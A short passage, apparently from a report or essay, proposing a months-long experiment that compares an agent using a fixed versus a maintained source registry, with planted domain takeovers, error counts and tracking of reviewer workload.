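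A proper test would run the same agent on the same questions for several months, with a fixed list and with a maintained one. Takeovers among any particular 500 sources would probably be too rare to measure, so the researchers would need to include domains of their own and change the content or ownership on known dates. They could then count the wrong answers and measure how long the agent kept using each bad source. They would also need to record how many good sources the registry suspended and how many hours the reviewers worked, because the registry will go out of date if its staff can't keep up with the reviews.
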